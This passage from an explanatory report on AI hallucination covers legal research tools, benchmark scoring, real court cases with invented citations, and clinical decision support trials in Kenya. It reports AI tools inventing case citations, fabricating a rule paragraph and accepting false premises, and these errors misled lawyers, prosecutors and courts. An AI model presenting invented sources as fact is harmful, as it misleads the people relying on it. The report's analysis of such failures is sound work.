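Four answers have settled 83 of the 128 combinations. The other 45 lie near the boundary between acceptance and rejection, where further questions are most informative.

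The procedure is clever and the arithmetic is right. It also uses the language model sensibly, since the model produced a good list of twenty questions for the grant decision but did badly at combining the answers. The model proposed fixed rules, such as "yes" if six of seven broad answers are "yes", without giving this team a reason to use them.

The evidence that the method reduces hallucination is much weaker. Kovalerchuk and Fegley count a hallucination wherever the model's decision rule differs from the expert's. Such a difference is a wrong guess about a private preference rather than a false statement of fact. They then compare rules they constructed themselves. In the most extreme case, the team's "true" rule accepts 8,191 of about a million combinations, and the model's supposed guess accepts only 22. The model would miss 99.7% of the acceptable projects while disagreeing with the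 team on just 0.8% of all combinations. The example usefully shows that a low overall error rate can hide a bad rule, but no language model produced the strict rule, and the calculation treats every combination as equally common. They present their case studies as demonstrations of the procedure and do not compare a model's advice with and without the expert's rule.

Monotonicity also fails for many medical factors in their natural form. For example, both too little and too much potassium in the blood are dangerous. The expert has to replace the level with the question "Is potassium in the normal range?", which works but discards how far from normal it is. Two drugs may also each help a patient but be harmful together, so the list needs a separate factor for the interaction. If the expert omits that factor, the method will consistently infer wrong answers for cases she never saw.

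Once the rule is complete, an ordinary program can apply it. One of the paper's examples, an American government standard for computer security, takes the highest of several risk ratings. The language model only has to read a description of a case and decide whether each factor holds. If a patient's notes don't mention potassium, the model may still answer "yes, in the normal range", and the expert's rule will then return a definite recommendation based on an invented fact.

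## Legal research tools and invented citations in court

Lawyers must cite the earlier court decisions they rely on so that the judge and the other side can find and read them. In 2023, two lawyers in New York filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* sanctioned them (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Companies that own large legal databases offered an apparent remedy: research assistants that use RAG to write answers from the company's own collection of cases and statutes.

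### The Stanford study of legal tools

Casetext told lawyers in 2023 that its assistant did not make up facts, and a Thomson Reuters executive said in early 2024 that RAG cut hallucinations in the company's Westlaw assistant "to nearly zero". None of the companies selling these tools published evidence for their claims. *Hallucination-Free?*, by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, provided some evidence in 2024 and appeared in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025.

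The researchers tested three products: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4, a general-purpose model. They wrote more than 200 legal questions by hand, registered them in advance so they could not drop or add any after seeing the answers, and put the same questions to all four systems. People then reviewed every answer for accuracy and for faithfulness to the sources it cited.

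In this study, an answer is a hallucination if it contains incorrect information or falsely asserts that a source supports a statement. This includes citing a real case for a statement it doesn't support, which is a more likely error than an invented case in a tool that draws on a genuine database. An answer is incomplete if it is a refusal, doesn't address the question, or gives no proper citation for its claims. All other answers are classed as accurate.

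The table shows the published rates and those that can be calculated from them because the three categories add up to 100%. The last column excludes incomplete answers.

| Tool (2024 version) | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 17% | about 18% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | about 25% | about 44% |
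| Ask Practical Law AI | under 23% | about 17% | over 60% | over 40% |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, so the databases helped. But Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate for different reasons. Lexis+ AI usually gave a correct answer with a proper source. Ask Practical Law AI mostly failed to give a usable answer, and when it did answer, it was wrong about as often as Westlaw's tool. A law firm that compared the two on hallucination rate alone would miss this difference, which is the same mistake described earlier for tiny models that decline nearly everything.

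One of Westlaw's failures shows that a tool with the right documents can still invent something. The tool was asked whether the deadlines in the bankruptcy rules for objecting to a discharge, the order that releases a debtor from debts, are jurisdictional. A court cannot overlook a jurisdictional deadline, even if the other side never complains that it was missed. The tool replied that a paragraph in Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure states that such deadlines are jurisdictional.

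Rule 4007 contains no such paragraph. The claim is probably wrong as well, because the Supreme Court held in *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004) that deadlines under a related rule are not jurisdictional. A lawyer who believed the tool might tell a client that a late objection was hopeless when it wasn't. Checking only that Rule 4007 exists would not reveal the error.

Two answers from a trial run, which don't count towards the rates, were wrong in other ways. Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as the current standard for abortion regulations, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. Like the pharmacist's old drug label, *Casey* was a real source that no longer applied. The other question, to Ask Practical Law AI, was why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the decision that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States. She had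 joined the majority, but the tool accepted the false premise and gave reasons for her dissent that concerned copyright in imported goods.

Magesh and colleagues explain that retrieval is harder for legal questions than for quiz questions. The answer may lie in several decisions from different years and courts, each of which modifies the last, and there may be no decision that settles a new question. Search systems also tend to rank documents by how closely their wording resembles the question, so they can rank an overruled decision highly.

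LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and that wording gives it a partial defence. The company keeps its promise if each link opens a real case, even if the sentence beside the link misstates the case. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that companies may define hallucination differently, and they score correctness separately from groundedness (whether the cited source supports the claim). They also object that the marketing often left the term undefined, so lawyers could not tell which risk the product had removed. The objection is fair, because a lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" is unlikely to conclude that she still has to check what each case says.

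The companies could also argue that the questions were unusually hard. The researchers designed them partly to expose weaknesses, so the share of everyday Westlaw queries that produced a false answer in 2024 may have been lower than a third. The difficulty affects the tools' absolute rates of false answers much more than their ranking, since they were all tested on the same questions.

All these scores are for 2024 products, and both the models and the search systems have changed a great deal since. Later tests use harder tasks. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, built a test in which models write briefs using real case law, some of which they find through a connection to CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions. The strongest models cited real cases, but according to Hicks, who writes for the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, even they sometimes conceded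 points their client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that another court had set aside.

Harvey also worked with the data company Snorkel AI on a set of research problems in American case law, described in Legal Support Network's *Introducing BigLaw bench*. Harvey chose problems that leading models could not solve even with web search, so the set is useful for tracking improvement but doesn't show how often a model fails at ordinary research.

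### No credit for a material hallucination

The most detailed current scores come from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, as run by Artificial Analysis. This version has 120 private tasks, five in each of 24 areas of legal practice. In a published example, the model receives a folder of contracts from a company for sale and has to report which ones the other party could end, or would have to consent to, if the company changes owner. The model works as an agent over many steps and produces a finished document.

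Three models, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, grade each document against a list of yes-or-no criteria for what it must contain. If two of the three mark every criterion as met, the task earns two-thirds of a point. If all three mark even one criterion as unmet, the task earns nothing.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* describes a check for hallucinations added in version 1.1. The check compares each document the model writes with the files it received and classifies confirmed errors as material or minor. Material errors would mislead a reader on a point of substance, while minor ones are real mistakes that probably wouldn't affect the legal interpretation. A single material error reduces the task's score to zero, however good the rest of the document is, but minor errors don't lower the score. Harvey asked for this rule after finding, in studies with lawyers,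 that hallucinations strongly affected which documents the lawyers preferred.

The last column of the table estimates how many tasks the rule cancels, which the average number of material errors per task doesn't directly show. The estimate assumes that errors fall on tasks at random, so with an average of *m* errors per task, the share of tasks with none is e<sup>−*m*</sup>.

| Model and effort | Score | Criteria met | Material errors per task | Tasks with none, if errors are random |
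|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2, maximum | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 | 97% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 | 94% |
| Muse Wonder Full, maximum | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 | 54% |
| Grok 4.7, extra high | 9.4% | 92.8% | 0.74 | 48% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, maximum | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 | 19% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, medium | 8.1% | 90.5% | 0.03 | 97% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 | 47% |

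The rule changes the ranking. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 meets more of the criteria than any other model in the top fifteen but ranks tenth, with about 200 material errors across the 120 tasks. If its errors fell at random, they would reduce its score to zero on four-fifths of the tasks, and it would have earned nearly half of the available credit on the rest. Errors probably cluster in the harder tasks, so the rule may lower its score by less than that. Still, without the rule Muse Spark might well rank ahead of Astra for Law, which makes about four material errors in the whole test.

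The best systems score low for a different reason. Astra for Law meets 94.4% of the criteria and rarely fails a task because of a hallucination, yet it earns only 20.8% of the credit, because a document that misses one criterion earns none. If misses were independent, 27 criteria per task would be enough to bring a 94.4% pass rate down to about 21%. Many of the failed documents may therefore lack only one or two points, which a supervising lawyer could add if she noticed they were missing.

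That proviso is a reason not to give false statements a special penalty. A lawyer can check a false statement about a contract by opening that contract, but she may have to read every contract to notice a missing clause. But a false statement can also go straight into a letter to a client, and a reader who finds one has reason to doubt the rest of the document. Harvey's evidence about what lawyers prefer supports the special penalty, though those preferences can only reflect the errors lawyers notice.

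AA-Omniscience left open whether models that guess when answering from memory also invent things when they have documents, and these results answer part of that question. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort had nearly the same hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, but Fable 5.2 makes about twelve times as many material errors as Astra on Harvey's tasks. A law firm therefore can't use a model's behaviour without sources to predict how it will handle the firm's contracts. Bias among the judges is unlikely to explain the gap, because the panel also includes Grok and Claude models, and models from those makers do badly on this measure. Artificial Analysis found little sign that judges favoured models from their own makers, and it averages the three judges' results to limit any bias.

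Comparisons with the first version are less useful. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that when that version launched in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2%, and 13 of the 28 models completed no task perfectly. Fable 5.2 now scores half as much as Fable 5 did. But Harvey also changed the tasks and the criteria, and Artificial Analysis replaced its single judge, so the lower score can't be attributed to the hallucination rule alone.

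The check compares a document with the files supplied for the task, so it works best on statements about contracts and memos. It is less useful for predicting whether a model will invent a precedent in a court filing when it hasn't been given the case law.

### A precedent that did not exist

In April 2024, police in England arrested a boy over a sexual offence he had allegedly committed against his younger sister when he was 11. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, decided in October 2025 to charge him. His solicitors asked it to reconsider, but on 21 April 2026 a senior Crown prosecutor decided to continue. Her written reasons cited *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529 three times. This is the standard form of citation for a 2024 decision of the Court of Appeal's criminal division.

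The cited case does not exist. The Chief Crown Prosecutor still confirmed the decision to prosecute six days later, and no one challenged the citation until the CPS disclosed the record to the boy's lawyers on 7 October. The lawyers found the problem almost at once, and by 15 October the prosecutor had signed a witness statement calling the citation an error. These dates come from the High Court's judgment in *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin), as reported in Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026).

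In her statement, the prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the principles she claimed to have taken from it were not in that decision either. They also argued that those principles were wrong in law and contrary to CPS guidance, and asked to add the point to their challenge.

As Rose explains in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (2026), Lord Justice Holgate and Mr Justice Wall took the question to be whether any principle in the record was wrong in law or contrary to the guidance, whatever its supposed source. They therefore did not have to decide whether *JTB* contained the principles. The boy's barrister accepted that this was the question and that several of the principles were uncontroversial. The judges had already rejected her criticisms of the others. They called the prosecutor's explanation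 "unsatisfactory", held that it made no difference to the outcome, and dismissed the challenge in their judgment of 29 October.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. An invented source can be attached to a correct statement of law, just as an unsupported summary of a drug leaflet can give the right dose. But the invented source still made the written record look more reliable than it was. A defendant who reads that the Court of Appeal has endorsed a principle has less reason to contest it, and the Chief Crown Prosecutor had less reason to check it.

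AI may have produced the *R v J* citation, but this is less certain than the headlines suggested. The judgment doesn't mention AI or explain where the citation came from. The *Guardian* reported on 3 November that it understood the source to be an AI response generated during an internet search. The CPS told the newspaper only that the error came from legal research on the internet. The CPS added that its policy bars using AI for legal decisions and requires human checks for accuracy.

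If the *Guardian* is right, the prosecutor may never have opened a chatbot. Search engines now place AI summaries above their results, so staff can easily break a rule about when they may use AI tools without noticing. The CPS's later lesson, that staff must cite case law from trusted legal sources, is better because it applies regardless of how they found the citation.

This was the second such episode for the CPS. In an extradition case involving two people wanted in Romania, it had cited two non-existent authorities to show that courts still followed an earlier House of Lords ruling. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that they first appeared in the CPS's grounds of opposition in 2025. A junior barrister then repeated them in a second document, and nobody noticed them when the court, which had the papers, gave permission for the appeals.

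The junior barrister eventually queried the two citations internally, shortly before the other side did. The main written argument, filed in February 2026, no longer relied on them but contained no statement that they were false. The CPS accepted in a letter of 3 March that the citations were inaccurate and later apologised again, as the Law Gazette reports. The judge dismissed the appeals and found that the errors had not affected the argument or his decision.

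### The State Farm filings

The lawyer responsible for the insurer State Farm's motions in a Los Angeles lawsuit made a more understandable mistake. She believed that her AI tool checked its citations against Westlaw, but the motions cited cases that don't exist. Lawyers for the former homeowner on the other side discovered this. LAist's *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026) reported the admission in August.

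The belief had some basis, because some legal tools do search a database before they write, and some look up each citation afterwards. A tool that searches first can still add a case from the model's parametric knowledge, which remains available while it writes, as the studies of conflicts between memory and documents showed. Looking up each finished citation would have caught the invented cases. The text of the answer looks much the same whichever safeguard a tool uses, or if it uses neither.

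A lawyer can test in a few minutes whether a legal research tool checks citations by giving it a paragraph with a made-up citation and asking it to check the paragraph. A tool that passes the paragraph isn't checking the citations. Catching the made-up citation shows only that the tool can catch a crude fake, but this is still better evidence than a product description.

In what appears to be the same case, a Los Angeles judge ordered a State Farm attorney to pay $999.99 for several motions that cited non-existent cases and included fabricated quotations. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* notes that one more cent would have required a notice to the State Bar of California, which disciplines lawyers. The judge evidently wanted to penalise the conduct without starting that process.

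False citations also appeared in an earlier, unrelated case involving State Farm, *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025). A lawyer used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to co-counsel at another large firm, who built it into the brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing. According to Plaintiff Magazine's *AI in the courts*, the court-appointed special master became suspicious when he had trouble finding some of the authorities. He imposed a $31,100 sanction on the firms, struck the briefs and refused any further relief on the issue the briefs addressed.

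Both *Lacey* and the extradition case went wrong when one lawyer received text from another. Each recipient could reasonably assume that a colleague had already read the cited cases, because before AI tools existed, someone who cited a case had nearly always read it.

### What the counts can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that involve material fabricated by AI. Hicks reports that by November 2026 it held more than 2,000 decisions from around the world. Most concern people who represented themselves, but more than 800, roughly two in five, involve licensed lawyers.

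The barrister Matthew Lee announced in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that his tracker of UK cases had reached 100 on 28 October 2026. It stood at 101 a few days later. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, separately searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools.

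These figures measure different things. The Bureau's 25 include a barrister's argument in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, which relied on a ruling that an AI tool had invented. But Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that they also include a police officer who had Microsoft's Copilot draft a victim's statement designed to make the reader weep and secure the longest sentence. The Court of Appeal condemned this serious misuse of AI, but it isn't a false citation. Lee's tracker includes suspected and disputed errors as well as confirmed ones.

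A case can enter an AI incident tracker without any finding that AI was involved. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that she hadn't checked them properly and couldn't explain where they came from, but denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that part. The court didn't decide whether AI had been used. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the research firm Axis Intelligence listed the case among 48 documented AI incidents and named generative AI as the system responsible. The lawyer's denial doesn't prove that AI wasn't used, and a language model is the most obvious source of a convincing but nonexistent case.

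Undercounting is probably the larger problem. A fabrication is counted only if a court notices it, mentions it in a decision, and publishes the decision. In March 2025, a Westlaw search found 11 American opinions from the previous 30 days that mentioned likely AI fabrications. *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that most American cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions seldom reach Westlaw. Lee has made the same point about Britain's lower courts.

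A year later, six American courts issued such opinions on a single day, four of them about filings by lawyers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions* (2026) picked that day because it was remarkable, so it shouldn't be used to estimate an annual total. Still, either the problem has grown or courts have become much better at spotting it. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether AI tools have become less reliable. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If twice as many people use a tool that is half as likely to invent a case, the number of incidents stays the same.

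A tracker can't compare tools without knowing how many filings people wrote with each one, and nobody has those numbers. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the AFP news agency found that people who filed hallucinated material had mostly used chatbots. That fits the Stanford result that legal databases reduce hallucinations, but it would also be true if chatbots were more common, particularly among people who can't afford a lawyer or a Westlaw subscription.

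The counts also overrepresent invented cases, because anyone can establish that a case doesn't exist and a judge can state it in a sentence. Deciding whether a real case supports the point it is cited for takes longer and is often open to argument, so a tracker of court decisions will contain few of the errors that made up much of the risk in the Stanford study. The counts do show that invented citations continue to reach courts more than three years after *Mata*, and that licensed lawyers file a large share of them.

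### Which safeguard catches which error

The easiest safeguard is to look up every citation in a database. CourtListener's lookup page takes a user to the cited case, one citation at a time. Developers can use an automated version that checks every citation in a brief against a database of more than 18 million and flags any it can't find. Such a lookup would have caught the invented cases in *Mata*. In Britain, a search of any comprehensive law database would have done the same for *R v J*.

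Even for detecting invented cases, looking up a citation has two weaknesses. The database may lack a real decision, so a failed search doesn't prove that the case was invented. An invented case name can also appear with a real volume and page number. The lookup then opens an unrelated decision, and the user has to notice that the names differ.

The lookup tool can't detect when a real case has been misdescribed. Hicks, whose organisation runs the tool, acknowledges this and recommends reading the case carefully. The tool also won't show that a later court has overturned a decision. For that, lawyers use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each case. A citator would have corrected the *Casey* answer from Lexis+ AI. Commercial citators require paid subscriptions, but Hicks's organisation is building a free one.

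Links to the exact passage are more useful than links to a case because they are quicker to check. If Westlaw's tool had linked its claim about bankruptcy deadlines to the text of Rule 4007, a lawyer could have seen in seconds that the paragraph was missing. But someone still has to open the link, and the passage may mislead when read on its own, for instance if it comes from a dissent or summarises an argument the court then rejected.

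| Safeguard | Invented case | Real case misdescribed | Real case since overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation lookup | Catches nearly all | Misses | Misses |
| Citator | Usually shows no entry | Misses | Catches |
| Link to the passage | Catches if someone opens it | Catches if someone reads enough of the context | Misses |
| Lawyer reads every case | Catches | Catches most | Misses without a citator |

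A Delaware dispute over legal fees, *Leiske v. Kidd*, shows why the middle column is the hardest. In January 2026, the defendants complained to the court that some of the quotations and points of law in the other side's brief were made up. A day later, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had revised the brief with an AI tool and hadn't checked the citations, and filed a corrected version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The new brief would have passed a check for false quotations, although it misstated the law as badly as the old one.

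AI tools might help courts check citations. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* introduces LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, with planted errors of five kinds. Most of the material comes from real federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI writing was common. The researchers tested five models, both on their own and as agents that could search legal databases and the web before answering. Human lawyers also stretch what a case says, so some excerpts treated as error-free may misdescribe a case, and a model that spotted this would be marked wrong.

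The value of an automatic checker depends on who uses it. Suppose a checker catches 90% of misdescribed cases and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. In a brief with 40 citations, two of them misdescribed, it will raise on average 1.8 correct flags and 1.9 false ones. This is very useful to the lawyer who wrote the brief, because she has about four cases to reread instead of 40. But if a court screens a thousand 40-citation briefs with no misdescribed cases, the same checker will raise about 2,000 false flags, so a flag is a reason to read the case but not enough to accuse anyone.

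Courts have so far put the burden of checking citations on the person who files them. In September 2025, a California appeal court dealt with an opening brief in which nearly all the quotations were fabricated. Bloomberg Law's *California Appeals Court Blasts Lawyer for AI-Generated Quotes* (2025) reports that the judges published the opinion as a warning. They stated that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer "has not personally read and verified". The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) records that another court soon quoted that standard when a motion cited one case that doesn't exist and another that doesn't support the point.

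The duty applies whether or not AI caused the error. Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) reports that a California court fined a lawyer $7,500 in December 2025 without deciding where his fabricated quotations came from, because whoever signs a brief is responsible for its contents. The Nebraska judges took the same view a year later. Courts therefore don't have to investigate a lawyer's software, and lawyers gain nothing by denying that they used AI.

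According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Florida went further in May 2026, when its Supreme Court amended its rules to require filings to include verification that the authorities in them exist and "are accurately cited". A lookup tool can check whether an authority exists. Accurate citation requires at least a correct reference and, on a broader reading, a case that supports the point. A lawyer who has verified this in writing can't easily argue later that she assumed the software had done it.

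Reading every case is the only one of these safeguards that catches most errors of both kinds, but it is also the slowest. At 20 minutes per citation, a brief with 30 citations takes ten hours to verify. That can use up much of the time the AI tool saved, which is why people skip it. Experiments on how far doctors defer to AI advice suggest that professional training doesn't remove the temptation to skip checking. Much of the checking therefore falls to opponents, who have the strongest motive to do it. They found the errors in *LYC*, in the State Farm motions and in *Leiske*. A person without a lawyer has the same motive to check an opponent's brief but often lacks the skill or access to a legal database.

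Sanctions, which are meant to make the ten hours worthwhile, vary widely. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts removed a California lawyer from an insurance case over fictitious citations and holdings in three filings, and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. The Los Angeles sanction was $999.99, and the judges in the two CPS cases ordered no penalty.

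English courts rely more on professional discipline than on fines. In *Ayinde*, a housing dispute with the London borough of Haringey, a barrister's submissions cited five cases that didn't exist. Irish Legal News' *England* reports that the judge called this "appalling professional misbehaviour" and sent his judgment to the regulators of both barristers and solicitors. In June 2025, the High Court warned that lawyers who misuse AI could face anything from a public rebuke to contempt proceedings or a referral to the police. The CPS cases came after that warning.

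A penalty deters only in proportion to the chance of being caught, and lawyers are much more likely to be caught citing an invented case than misdescribing a real one. Lawyers who respond sensibly to that risk will therefore check that the cited cases exist, which takes minutes, before they commit to reading them all. As this check becomes routine, invented cases should become rarer in court. Misdescribed cases may not, and a busy judge has less reason to look further when every citation in a brief leads to a real decision.

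## Clinical decision support

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised year of practice. They treat everything from infants' fevers to chest pain. In January 2025, Penda gave half of these clinicians AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check their notes during a visit and warn them of possible mistakes. Unlike the lawyers in the previous section, who had to check text a model had written, Penda's clinicians write the notes that the model checks.

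### When AI Consult interrupts

The clinician types in the patient's electronic record as usual. Whenever she moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The prompt also includes a summary of relevant guidelines, details about Penda's clinics, and examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider, in under three seconds on average.

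Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can still keep her plan. In one visit, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how much depended on where Penda set these levels. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert, because a clinician can't sensibly choose tests without them. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts until Penda relaxed the rule because they were so common. Early testing exposed a worse fault. If a clinician acknowledged a red alert while typing in the next field, the software checked that unfinished field too, and often produced another red alert. Penda added the green tick late, after clinicians kept waiting in case a warning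 was still coming.

This arrangement uses what the model learned in training, which covers far more conditions than any set of fixed rules. An earlier rule-based system at Penda had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%, but only for some common conditions. The clinician can compare the model's answer with her own plan and the patient in front of her, so she will usually lose only a minute if the model invents an objection. She has much less protection when the model misses something, since a green tick gives her no reason to look again.

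### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues, who work at Penda and OpenAI, compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who didn't, across 15 clinics. Penda had randomly assigned the clinicians to the two groups within each clinic. The study covered about 39,600 visits between January and April 2025 (the two groups add up to 39,579, but the abstract gives 39,849). A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits on a five-point scale, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The two lowest ratings counted as errors.

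The table shows results for the main period, from March. The error rates follow from the published relative reductions and number of visits needed to prevent one error.

| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

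If the effect held across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, the tool would prevent treatment errors in about 29,000 of them. But the raters still found a treatment error in about half the visits where the clinician had the tool. The raters were strict, and when two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance. This disagreement makes the absolute rates doubtful, but it can't easily explain the difference between the groups, because the raters didn't know which clinicians had the tool.

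A more serious objection is that the raters judged the notes rather than the care itself. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their typical note was 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. A fuller note may make the same care look better. This probably explains part of the large improvement in history-taking, but it explains less of the drop in wrong prescriptions. When GPT-4.1 rated the visits, it found a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% when doctors rated them. The larger reduction isn't surprising, because clinicians had been revising those notes to pass another language model's checks.

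The benefit also depended on how Penda managed the tool's use. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been chance. The software ran silently for clinicians without access, so Penda could see how often they would have finished a visit with an unresolved red alert. The rate was 35–40% in both groups at first, so clinicians with the tool were largely ignoring the warnings or not seeing them. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached clinicians individually, and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

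The share of those clinicians' visits with an initial red alert also fell from 45% to 35%, while it hardly changed in the other group. The clinicians had evidently learned something, but the figures can't distinguish better medicine from better knowledge of what triggers an alert. Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts also gives them a reason to follow an alert that is wrong.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and Penda found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In three of the reports, the tool had failed to suggest a safer course, including a case where a clinician prescribed a drug unsafe in early pregnancy. Two patients died in cases where the tool had produced red alerts. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the group without access to the tool. The other was an infant with low oxygen levels. The tool recommended oxygen, but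 nobody knows whether the clinician saw that alert.

### What happened to patients

In routine follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Patients' reports are also an imperfect measure. Patients who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones, perhaps because they had wanted those drugs.

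*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, followed 9,691 patients of 103 Penda clinicians from April 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family doctors decided whether treatment had failed. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

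Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the AI tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians didn't (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The uncertainty range was 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports the 23% as a decrease in treatment failures, but the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment mattered because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, and another contributed 329 with it and 24 without.

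The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was optimistic given that only 2% of treatments fail. WNYC reports that a conclusive trial would need about 139,000 people. Agweyu and colleagues therefore consider a large benefit unlikely but a small one possible.

In the same trial, the panel rated the notes of clinicians with the tool higher, with about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for both diagnosis and treatment plan. But the researchers found little change in the particular decisions they counted. Clinicians with the tool prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients, compared with 79% for those without it, and were no more likely to detect high blood pressure. These results make it more plausible that some of the improvement in the earlier study was in the writing.

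The trial also tested the software under ordinary conditions, without the campaign Penda ran in the earlier study to get clinicians to use it. It introduced no new incentives to use the tool, and clinicians fully followed only 195 of 1,000 red alerts that the panel examined. Cost is not an obstacle, since the model cost 4 cents per patient and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

### What models invent in medicine

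Kim, Jeong and colleagues, in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, define a medical hallucination as any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content. They divide such content into five groups, which the pharmacist's question about a maximum dose can illustrate:

- **Factual errors.** The model gives a limit of 50 mg when no label ever has.
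- **Outdated references.** It gives 60 mg, from the old label.
- **Spurious correlations.** It mixes up the limits of two related drugs.
- **Fabricated sources or guidelines.** It gives the right dose but attributes it to a guideline that doesn't exist.
- **Incomplete chains of reasoning.** It gives the right limit for most adults and overlooks that this patient's kidneys are failing.

This definition is much broader than most discussed earlier, since it includes outdated facts and bad reasoning. Kim and colleagues also compare these errors with doctors' own biases. A model may propose a diagnosis because it is common in the training text, much as a doctor may think first of a disease she saw last week. The causes and remedies differ, though. A doctor can learn to pause and consider alternatives, while a model may not have been trained on the newer evidence.

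Kim and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning and web search both reduced hallucinations on medical questions but did not eliminate them. The reasoning result is consistent with AbstentionBench, where models trained to reason became more accurate but less likely to decline to answer. Kim and colleagues also surveyed clinicians in several countries about hallucinations they had encountered in practice or research, and respondents called for clearer ethical and regulatory guidelines as well as better technology.

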